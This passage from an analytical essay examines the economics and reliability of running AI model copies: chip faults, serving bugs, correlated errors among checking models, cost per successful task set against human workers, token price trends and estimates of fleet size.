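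Among AI chips known to be defective, the median error rate was 916,000 wrong results per billion chip-hours, or one every 45 days per chip. A fleet of 480,000 chips, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI, would contain about 480 defective chips, which at that rate would produce around ten wrong results a day. The true number could be much higher, because the worst chips may have error rates far above the median.

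In training, one wrong number can spread to the whole model through the exchanged corrections. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Finding the source is slow. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing, and Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to just seven servers after investigations that lasted from hours to days. In one case, 32 of a model's two trillion weights had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

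In a service, a wrong result usually damages one answer, or the rest of a copy's work if the mistake stays in its context. A fault that altered the stored weights would affect every copy on the instance until someone reloaded the weights. Neither problem slows the chip's production of tokens. Running all the work twice on different chips and comparing the results would expose most such faults, but it would halve the number of copies.

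### Faults in the serving software

Software faults can affect far more answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, the service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change to the way the service spread its load. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had trouble repeatedly.
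- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes made very unlikely tokens look likely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors.
- Also on 25 August, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden fault in the software that compiles models for TPUs. The program could then discard the most probable token.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different hardware.

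The compiler fault gave completely wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. An answer could therefore depend on how many other copies shared the chip.

Smaller variations occur on healthy systems too. Most services pick each token at random from the likely ones, so two copies given the same text soon diverge. Even without that randomness, rounding can make their outputs differ. Computers round after each addition, and serving software may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which can alter the last digit of the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one is chosen, and everything the copy writes afterwards depends on that choice. On Anthropic's TPUs, one part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used 32-bit numbers, and because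 of this difference the two parts produced different results for the most probable token.

An estimate of finished work should subtract the share of requests that a bug affects, multiplied by the share of those that it ruins. Anthropic hasn't published what share of Sonnet 4's misdirected requests were ruined. If, for illustration, half of those in the worst hour had been useless, the model would have lost 8% of its useful output while its token count stayed the same.

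### Errors that copies share

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so the TPU bugs did not affect copies running on the other two. Using different chips does not correct a misconception that a model learned in training, because every copy has the same weights.

This matters most when some copies check the work of others. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, all three miss the same error 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, they miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Between these extremes, suppose the checkers behave as one in a share *c* of cases and independently in the rest:

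**chance that all three miss an error = *c* × 10% + (1 − *c*) × 0.1%**

| Share of cases in which the checkers act as one | All three miss the error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

Acting as one in just a tenth of cases makes a joint failure eleven times as likely as it is for independent checkers.

Even different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which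 would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Two of the 71 models come close to being copies. Meta built one, which can process images, on a language model related to the other, and when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a measure that would also suit true copies. It samples several answers to each question from two models, pairs them up, leaves out pairs in which both are right, and counts how many of the rest share the same wrong answer.

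Forecasts give a rough estimate of what extra copies are worth. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, averaging *n* of them is as good as averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At 0.77, three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and a million would be worth only 1.3. At 0.2, a million people would be worth five. The 0.77 figure may exaggerate shared mistakes, since forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 60% chance will all err in the same direction whether or not it happens.

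Kim and colleagues found that using models from different companies lowered agreement on errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points, other things being equal. Varying the prompt may not help much either. They cite earlier work in which a single model's outputs remained similar despite new prompts and more random sampling, although that work measured variety in tasks such as writing code, which is not quite the same as shared error.

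Voting also had a disappointing result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The vote also counted weak models as heavily as strong ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote did not always select it.

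Checking a copy's work against outside evidence can catch errors that another copy of the same model might miss. Running its code can reveal a bug that every copy overlooks when reading it, and looking up the statute can correct a false belief about the law. Where no such test exists, an estimate shouldn't treat approval from ten copies as ten times the assurance of approval from one.

When copies work on separate tasks, shared errors don't change the average output, but they make it vary more. A thousand copies that each fail 10% of the time will average 100 failures, however closely their errors are related. Independent errors would nearly always produce between 70 and 130 failures, but if the errors are closely related, almost every task could succeed one day and most could fail the next.

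## Pricing finished work instead of tokens

A failed attempt uses up tokens just as a successful one does, and someone usually has to check both to tell them apart. The price of finished work is therefore:

**cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success**

Suppose an attempt costs $5 in tokens, checking the result takes $20 of someone's time, and half of all attempts succeed. Each attempt costs $25 including the check, and a success takes two attempts on average, so each success costs $50. Halving the price of tokens lowers this to $45. Halving the cost of checking lowers it to $30, and raising the chance of success to 75% lowers it to about $33.

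The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. If it misses a tenth of them, and each one missed later causes $200 of damage, the damage adds an average of $10 to every attempt and raises the cost per good result to $70. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Copies share their model's errors, so if one copy fails a task, the next is more likely than average to fail it too.

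Most tokens in an attempt are cheap. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for agents working on software tasks, at Kimi K3's list prices. At low reasoning effort, input from stored prefixes made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Pricing every token at the output rate would overestimate the bill about 15-fold, and counting only the output would miss nearly half of it.

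Paying more per attempt can lower the cost of each success. On one task in the same study, agents given only the original bug report solved it 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at higher effort. If the higher effort doubled the cost of an attempt from $5 to $10 and checking each attempt cost $20, the average cost per success would fall from $53 to $30. Structured instructions helped about as much as more reasoning, with agents that received them solving the task more than 99% of the time.

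### How the cost grows with the length of a task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times people on software tasks and then measures how often AI agents complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule explained METR's results on research-engineering tasks. An agent seemed to have the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so its chance of success halves each time the task grows by one horizon:

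**chance of success = (1/2)^(task length ÷ time horizon)**

An agent with a four-hour horizon completes half of all four-hour tasks, a quarter of eight-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 16-hour tasks. The number of attempts needed for a success doubles with every additional four hours of task length, so the cost per success grows exponentially.

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data:

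**chance of success = (1/2)^((task length ÷ time horizon)ᵏ)**

If *k* is 1, this is the old rule. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This is possibly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so some long tasks are easy enough for an agent to finish.

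The table compares the two rules for an agent with a four-hour horizon. The assumed costs per hour of human work in the task are $10 for an attempt, $20 for checking it, and $120 for an engineer.

| Task length | Chance of success, *k* = 1 | Cost per success | Chance of success, *k* = 0.6 | Cost per success | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | $36 | 74% | $41 | $120 |
| 4 hours | 50% | $240 | 50% | $240 | $480 |
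| 8 hours | 25% | $960 | 35% | $690 | $960 |
| 16 hours | 6% | $7,680 | 20% | $2,360 | $1,920 |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | $1.2 million | 6% | $19,000 | $4,800 |

The choice of rule changes the answer 65-fold for a 40-hour task, and it also changes how much a price cut helps. With a constant failure rate, the agent is cheaper than the engineer on tasks of up to eight hours. Halving the cost of both attempts and checks extends this to 12 hours, and doubling the agent's horizon extends it to 16. When *k* is 0.6, the agent is cheaper up to about 13 hours, and either change extends this to about 25. The argument that cheaper tokens can't make up for unreliable agents is therefore much stronger with a constant failure rate, the rule Ord has abandoned.

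METR fits another curve, the log-logistic. Under this curve, the chance of success on long tasks falls as a power of task length, so the cost per success doesn't grow exponentially. According to Ord, Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than his own. The two curves differ most where there is the least data. For the longest task that an agent completes 99% of the time, Hamilton's curve gives one-twentieth of the length that METR's does, and Ord regards such figures as deeply uncertain.

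An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by splitting a job. If a 16-hour job divides into four parts of four hours, and someone checks each part before the next begins, together they cost $960 under either rule, half the engineer's price. This works only if the parts can be checked separately, and the $960 excludes the cost of handing work from one part to the next.

### Ord's hourly rates

The $10 an hour in the table is an assumption. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to find out what agents cost in practice. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would take to do the task. He worried that the horizons in METR's charts might be growing partly because developers spend more and more on each task.

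Ord couldn't answer the question from METR's total spending, because METR tries to find the best a model can do and so keeps an agent running until more spending stops helping, and sometimes long after. He instead used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task. He drew lines of constant hourly cost across it. The lowest-cost line that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly rate, and he called the point where they touch the sweet spot. Beyond that point, cost grows proportionally faster than the time horizon.

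Since an agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon, the cost per success is twice Ord's hourly rate, even before anyone checks the work:

| Agent | Ord's rate per hour of human work | Cost per hour of successful work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its cheapest | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Grok 4, where its curve flattens | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5, on 45-minute tasks | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5, on two-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
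| o3, at its cheapest | $40 | $80 |
| o3, on 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | $700 |
| Human engineer, at best | $120 | |

If checking costs $20 per hour of work, Grok 4's cheapest rate rises to about $41 per hour of successful work, and nearly all of that pays the person who checks. At the highest rates, the tokens alone can cost more than the engineer.

The models' horizons varied about 15-fold, while their cheapest hourly rates varied 100-fold, and models with longer horizons tended to have higher rates. Ord found the same pattern at the point where the curves flatten, which he defined as where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, practical use of agents will fall further behind METR's headline trend.

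The chart is good evidence that an agent becomes very expensive near the limit of its ability. It is much weaker evidence for a trend over time, because it covers only a handful of models and Ord did not plot their costs against release dates or calculate a correlation. He also suspected that the OpenAI models looked several times too expensive, because METR had estimated their prices from those of an older model, o1. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, shows the same link between long horizons and high token use. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller in that chart, which supports his suspicion. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date.

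### Whether high costs last

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best available when it came out. Such a comparison shows what a new ability costs when it first appears, but not how much cheaper it gets afterwards. In the paper's example from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third.

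Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so part of the measured fall may not carry over to real tasks.

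These claims are compatible with Ord's. If an agent can first do a task at ten times a person's price, it will match that price in 12 to 17 months at Epoch AI's rates. If it starts at a hundred times the price, it will take two to three years. The wait grows with each new ability only if the starting price keeps rising relative to a person's, and that part of Ord's argument has the least data behind it. The Epoch AI article notes that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has pointed out that the starting price matters only relative to what a person would charge.

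Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argues in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all, with relatively few tasks in the expensive middle range. Spending more on an agent solves many problems cheaply but soon stops helping, while spending more on people keeps producing results. He presents this as a broad generalisation, and thinks the easiest part to test is the claim that an extra 1% of spending adds less to an agent's results than to a person's, at every level of spending.

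Cunningham draws a conclusion about budgets from this. A company should keep spending on agents until another dollar brings in only one more dollar of value. At that point:

**spending ÷ value = percentage gain in value from 1% more spending**

If 1% more spending adds 0.1% more value, the company is getting $10 of value for each dollar it spends. Agents could therefore do a large part of a company's useful work while using a small part of its budget. The formula adds the value of agents' work to the value of people's work as if the two were separate, which is often untrue when people direct the agents.

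Ord's figures partly support Cunningham's claim. GPT-5 went from much cheaper than the engineer to no cheaper over a narrow range of task lengths, with its hourly rate rising from about a ninth of the engineer's $120 for 45-minute tasks to the full $120 for two-hour tasks. Spending per attempt covered a wide range, however, from about $10 to $240. The o3 figures are harder to reconcile with the claim, since o3 could do 1.5-hour tasks at nearly three times the engineer's rate. If METR's estimated prices for o3 were several times too high, as Ord suspected, o3 might not be an exception.

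### Three price trends

The price of a token from a particular model, the price of a fixed level of performance, and the price of the best performance available have changed at very different rates, and the last has risen. Forecasts often use a fall in one of these prices to predict another price.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied posted prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026, using 21,024 prices for 3,208 models. Tracking each model's price from month to month shows almost no change, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. To capture that improvement, Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, then estimated how the price per token changed for a given level of capability.

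Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed from April 2024 to November 2025, using only models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones. An older estimate from Epoch AI tracks the token price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Epoch AI published a newer estimate in September 2026, which Zhu describes as covering the cost of completing tasks with the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget.

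| What is priced | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Zhu | Falls 7% |
| A token at fixed capability, across the market | Zhu | Falls about 40% |
| A token at a fixed score, from the cheapest model | Epoch AI | Falls 9- to 900-fold |
| A benchmark run at a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
| Completed tasks at fixed performance | Epoch AI | Falls 13-fold |
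| A benchmark run by the best model available | Gundlach and colleagues | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

The last two rows are consistent. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one did. Their estimate for the best models is rough because their samples contain only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

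The estimates for fixed performance are harder to reconcile. A 40% fall means a dollar buys 1.7 times as much after a year, compared with 13 times in Epoch AI's newer estimate. Part of the difference arises because Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that no careful buyer would choose, while Epoch AI follows the cheapest option. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest models above each of two capability levels, prices still fell by just 37% and 57% a year.

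The estimated rate of decline also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's newer figure covers the years since 2023. In Zhu's index, two months in 2025 account for half of the total fall, and prices didn't measurably fall between January and July 2026. A few new models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5, caused most of the drop. An annual rate based on so few price drops is a poor guide to the next year.

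Changes in token use can also make the price of finished work fall more slowly or more quickly than the price per token. Gundlach and colleagues think the price decline they found is smaller than the one in Epoch AI's older estimate partly because reasoning models write far more tokens per question. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, by contrast, GPT-5.2 used about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini, so the cost of the work fell to a third, although an index of token prices would have shown an increase because each token cost roughly three times as much.

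The estimates also depend on which benchmarks are used. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the central estimate of the annual fall shrank from 40% to 29%, and the data no longer ruled out a rise. Epoch AI regards its older estimate as poor evidence, because it doesn't account for reasoning models and is probably unusually sensitive to models having seen the benchmarks in training. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science and 11.7-fold on a mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, it fell 4.7-fold, but the estimate rests on so few models that the true figure could be anywhere from a small rise to a 32-fold fall. On the science test, the price of the highest scores fell about 31-fold a year, and that of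 the lowest only 1.7-fold.

The estimate for software tasks is the weakest of these, but also the most relevant, because those tasks are closest to the work that agents do for companies. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task but could not tell whether the price had risen or fallen. An earlier version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The index also included only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so it can't confirm or refute the 13-fold fall.

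A buyer who keeps using the same model should expect its token price to stay nearly flat. The price trend for a fixed level of performance helps predict when an existing ability will become affordable, but predicting the cost of next year's best agent requires the trend for the best models. In the opening example, a tenfold fall in the cost of an attempt lowers the cost per success only from $50 to $41, because checking each attempt still costs $20. A better model that succeeded 75% of the time would lower the original $50 to $47 if it cost three times as much per attempt, but raise it to $93 if it cost ten times as much.

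### The cost of an attempt and the cost of a solution

Epoch AI's tests on unsolved mathematics problems show how much these costs can differ. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check proofs. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

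Of the five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It settled two of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 and the other for $247. Counting failed attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate.

Even that figure understates the run's cost. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the test used the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that were supposed to stop at $300 really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at Astra's real prices, which ruled out one of the three solutions because it had cost $405. At those prices, the whole run cost about $37,000, or roughly $12,000 for each of the three solutions.

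Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for all attempts together:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, so 98% of the money went on failed attempts. These later attempts didn't follow the benchmark's rules, and the $44,000 isn't the price of a solution under any fixed procedure.

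Announcements of successes usually give the smaller figure, which excludes failed attempts. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to solve ten problems would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices, or $200 per problem. At Astra's prices, it would be about $400 per problem. The cheapest solutions to Epoch AI's five problems average $317, which is close to OpenAI's figure but about 1/140 of Epoch AI's cost per solved problem when failures are included.

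Astra's 3% success rate is an average over problems with very different chances of being solved. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, at an average cost of $159 and $211, but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others. Spending another $10,000 on one of those 56 might therefore not solve it. Someone who could tell in advance which problems Astra would solve could pay around $200 for a solution instead of $10,000.

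Checking cost almost nothing here because software verified each proof, but the model had to write its whole argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model might find a correct argument and then use up its budget while formalising it. Attempts might succeed more often with ordinary proofs, but mathematicians would have to read all the failed ones.

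The $10,000 figure is for one model at one budget and may soon be out of date. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### Comparing a copy with an employee

A company can price its own work in the same way, and it doesn't need to guess how many tokens a person thinks per second. It can follow these steps:

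1. Choose a sample of real tasks and decide what counts as finished. Use the same standard for the copy and the employee.
2. Add up the employee's pay, benefits and overheads, and divide by the hours spent on tasks. Hours in which the employee is paid but has nothing to do make the other hours more expensive.
3. Record the full bill for the copy's attempts, including input and failures, and add the time people spend writing instructions.
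4. Time how long people take to check each kind of work.
5. Count how many failures the checks catch and how many they miss, and record what it costs to put each kind right.
6. If the company rents its own chips, divide the rent by the work they actually do, including the hours when they stand idle. A provider that charges by the token has already included this in its price.

Suppose an employee costs $120 per paid hour and spends 80% of those hours on tasks, so a productive hour costs $150. A typical task takes the employee two hours. The copy attempts each task once, and the employee takes over if a check finds that the copy has failed, which happens on 35% of tasks. On another 5%, the check misses errors that later take four hours to repair.

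| Cost per task | Employee | Copy, with the employee as backup |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | | $30 (12 minutes) |
| Doing the work | $300 (2 hours) | $10 (tokens) |
| Checking | $50 (20 minutes) | $60 (24 minutes) |
| Rework after a check | $30 (1 hour for a fifth of tasks) | $133 (35% of $380) |
| Repairing missed errors | | $30 (5% of $600) |
| Total | $380 | $263 |

The copy saves 31%, although its tokens cost a thirtieth as much as the employee's two hours of work. Halving the token price would save another $5, while cutting the failures that reach the employee from 35% to 15% would save $76. If the company rented its own server and the $10 token cost was based on constant use, using the server only a quarter of the time would raise the token cost to $40 and the total to $293.

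Having an employee as backup also changes how reliable a copy needs to be. The copy's attempt costs $100, including instructions and checking, and each success saves $380. Ignoring missed errors, an attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 26%. A second attempt costs $70 because it can reuse the instructions, so it needs a chance above 18%. Its chance of success will usually be lower than the first attempt's, because the easier tasks have already succeeded. A company that then hands the task to the employee avoids the very large costs in the bottom row of the task-length table, which arise only if it keeps retrying until the agent succeeds.

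The saving also depends on how the employee uses the freed time. In this example, the copy frees only about 50 minutes per task after subtracting the time spent on instructions, checks, rework and repairs. If the employee has other useful work to do, that time is worth its full price. If the employee waits for the copy to finish while earning the same salary, the company saves nothing and also has to pay for the tokens.

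## Sizing a whole fleet

DeepSeek's service ran about 51 copies per chip. A fleet, whether a company's or the world's, also includes chips that do other work and chips that wait for busy hours, so the count needs two more factors:

**copies = chips × share used for inference × share of those busy on average × copies per chip**

The third factor allows for peaks in demand. DeepSeek's average use was 82% of its peak, and faults lower this to about 80%. The formula has no separate term for utilisation because a count of copies taken from a running service already includes losses from imperfect utilisation.

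Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so estimates of their size use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. The unit leaves out memory, which often limits how many copies a chip can run. This omission matters little for Nvidia's B200, which Dean rates at 2.5 H100s in arithmetic and 2.2 in memory bandwidth.

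### From megawatts to copies

Companies rarely publish their chip counts, but outsiders can estimate a data centre's power from permits and from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a capacity of about 946 megawatts for the computing hardware at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis. Colossus 2 was the largest site in September 2026 and the second largest by November, behind the 1,037-megawatt New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. About 80% of such estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

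Colossus 2 has 946,000 H100-equivalents, assuming 1 kilowatt for each. If each one runs 51 copies of DeepSeek's 2025 models, Colossus 2 could run 48 million copies, each at 21 tokens per second with a context of about 5,000 tokens.

The 1-kilowatt figure is reasonable for recent American sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 must then have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, at about 0.8 kilowatts each. Using 0.8 kilowatts instead of 1 would raise the count to 59 million copies. Horinger needs about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 1-kilowatt figure can be far off for other chips.

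The 48 million needs several corrections before it says much about agents running a leading model in 2026:

- **Newer chips and software.** The 20 billion tokens per second that Epoch AI estimates for the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips come to about 2,400 per H100-equivalent, if each chip counts as 2.5. DeepSeek's chips managed about 1,070. This doubles the count.
- **A larger model.** OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, which is about the size of DeepSeek's 2025 models. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is margin and that Kimi sells close to cost, so a GPT-5.5 token would take about four times as much chip time. If OpenAI instead had Anthropic's 85% margin, the two would cost nearly the same to run.
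- **Contexts of 100,000 tokens.** Each cache becomes 20 times as large, so a twentieth as many fit in the same space. Compression like DeepSeek V4's would reduce the loss to a factor of about two. If the service stored no prefixes and had to process the whole input for every request, the loss would be about 27-fold, interpolating between Epoch AI's estimates for 25,000 and 128,000 tokens.
- **Higher speed.** At 84 tokens per second, each copy uses four times as many tokens as at 21. Smaller batches also cost some throughput. On a GB300 rack, tokens became 1.6 times as expensive between 45 and 97 tokens per second, and the middle and low cases assume the same loss.
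- **Other uses of the chips.** According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went about half to inference and half to research and training. The low case uses a quarter, close to the share of Anthropic's computing bill that went to paying customers.

| Correction | High case | Middle case | Low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 48 million | 48 million | 48 million |
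| Newer chips and software | × 2: 96 million | × 2: 96 million | × 2: 96 million |
| Larger model | None: 96 million | ÷ 2: 48 million | ÷ 4: 24 million |
| 100,000-token contexts | ÷ 2: 48 million | ÷ 20: 2.4 million | ÷ 27: 890,000 |
| 84 tokens per second | ÷ 4: 12 million | ÷ 6.4: 380,000 | ÷ 6.4: 140,000 |
| Share used for inference | 50%: 6 million | 50%: 190,000 | 25%: 35,000 |
| Reserve for peaks and faults | 80%: 4.8 million | 80%: 150,000 | 80%: 28,000 |

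The result ranges from 28,000 to 4.8 million copies. The treatment of long contexts matters most, changing the answer 13-fold, while model size changes it fourfold and the inference share twofold. Knowing how the model stores its cache and how often the service reuses prefixes would remove most of the uncertainty.

Multiplying the corrections probably makes the low case too low. Long contexts already force small batches, so running each copy faster would reduce throughput less than the table assumes. Total output also falls less than the number of copies, since the remaining copies generate tokens four times as fast. In the middle case, the number of copies falls 320-fold from the starting point and total tokens per second fall 80-fold.

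The same ratios give a rough worldwide figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. Sixteen million would support about 2.6 million copies in the middle case, and between 500,000 and 80 million across the range. Many of those chips don't run language models, so the actual number of copies was probably lower under the same assumptions.

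### The AI 2027 forecast and what followed

In April 2025 Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 to that annual growth, and higher production a factor of 1.65. He expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20%, because AI developers would outbid other users.

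He then divided up the leading company's chips. In the last quarter of 2027 it would have 15 million H100-equivalents on average:

| Use | Share |
|---|---|
| Research experiments | 35% |
| Generating training data | 22% |
| Training runs | 20% |
| Serving customers | 13% |
| Running AI researchers | 6% |
| Monitoring the AI systems | 4% |

The share for AI researchers is small because Dean expected ideas to become plentiful and experiments scarce. He called this allocation a best guess, while he described his forecasts of chip production and ownership as informed but uncertain.

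Even 6% comes to about a million H100-equivalents. In Dean's table, these chips run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each. His summary gives about a million copies at 500 words per second, which would be 2.6 times as much output, but only the table is consistent with the rest of his calculation. The copies in the table use a model with 2 trillion weights, a fifth of the size he assumed for early 2027, so the forecast depends on rapid progress in shrinking models as well as on the number of chips.

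Later estimates support the hardware side of the forecast:

| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | About twofold | About threefold |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | 460,000 | 386,000 |
| Leading company's share, late 2025 | 9% | 10% to 15% |
| Leading company's share for customers, 2025 | 30% | About 50% |

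OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thought another fourfold increase was likely in 2026. That would give OpenAI about 7 million, which is the average that Dean expected for his leading company in early 2027. The last row is harder to compare because a company may count generating training data as research, even though the chips are running a model.

The forecast's 6% remains untested. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month, which suggests the share could change quickly. At that pace, a use that took 1% of a fixed fleet would take 64% six months later, so the growth would have to slow or displace experiments and customers.

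Chip ownership is also a poor guide to how many chips an AI lab uses. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, but it says that about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, and its research lab, DeepMind, shares the rest with search and advertising. Counting Google's whole fleet as DeepMind's would put DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. Epoch AI's median estimates of chips used put OpenAI slightly ahead, at 1.74 million to 1.58 million, though the ranges overlap widely.

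### Why agents and users don't measure capacity

Two figures reported in September 2026 look like fleet sizes. Anthropic's main internal research platform was running about 30,000 agents at once, and OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users.

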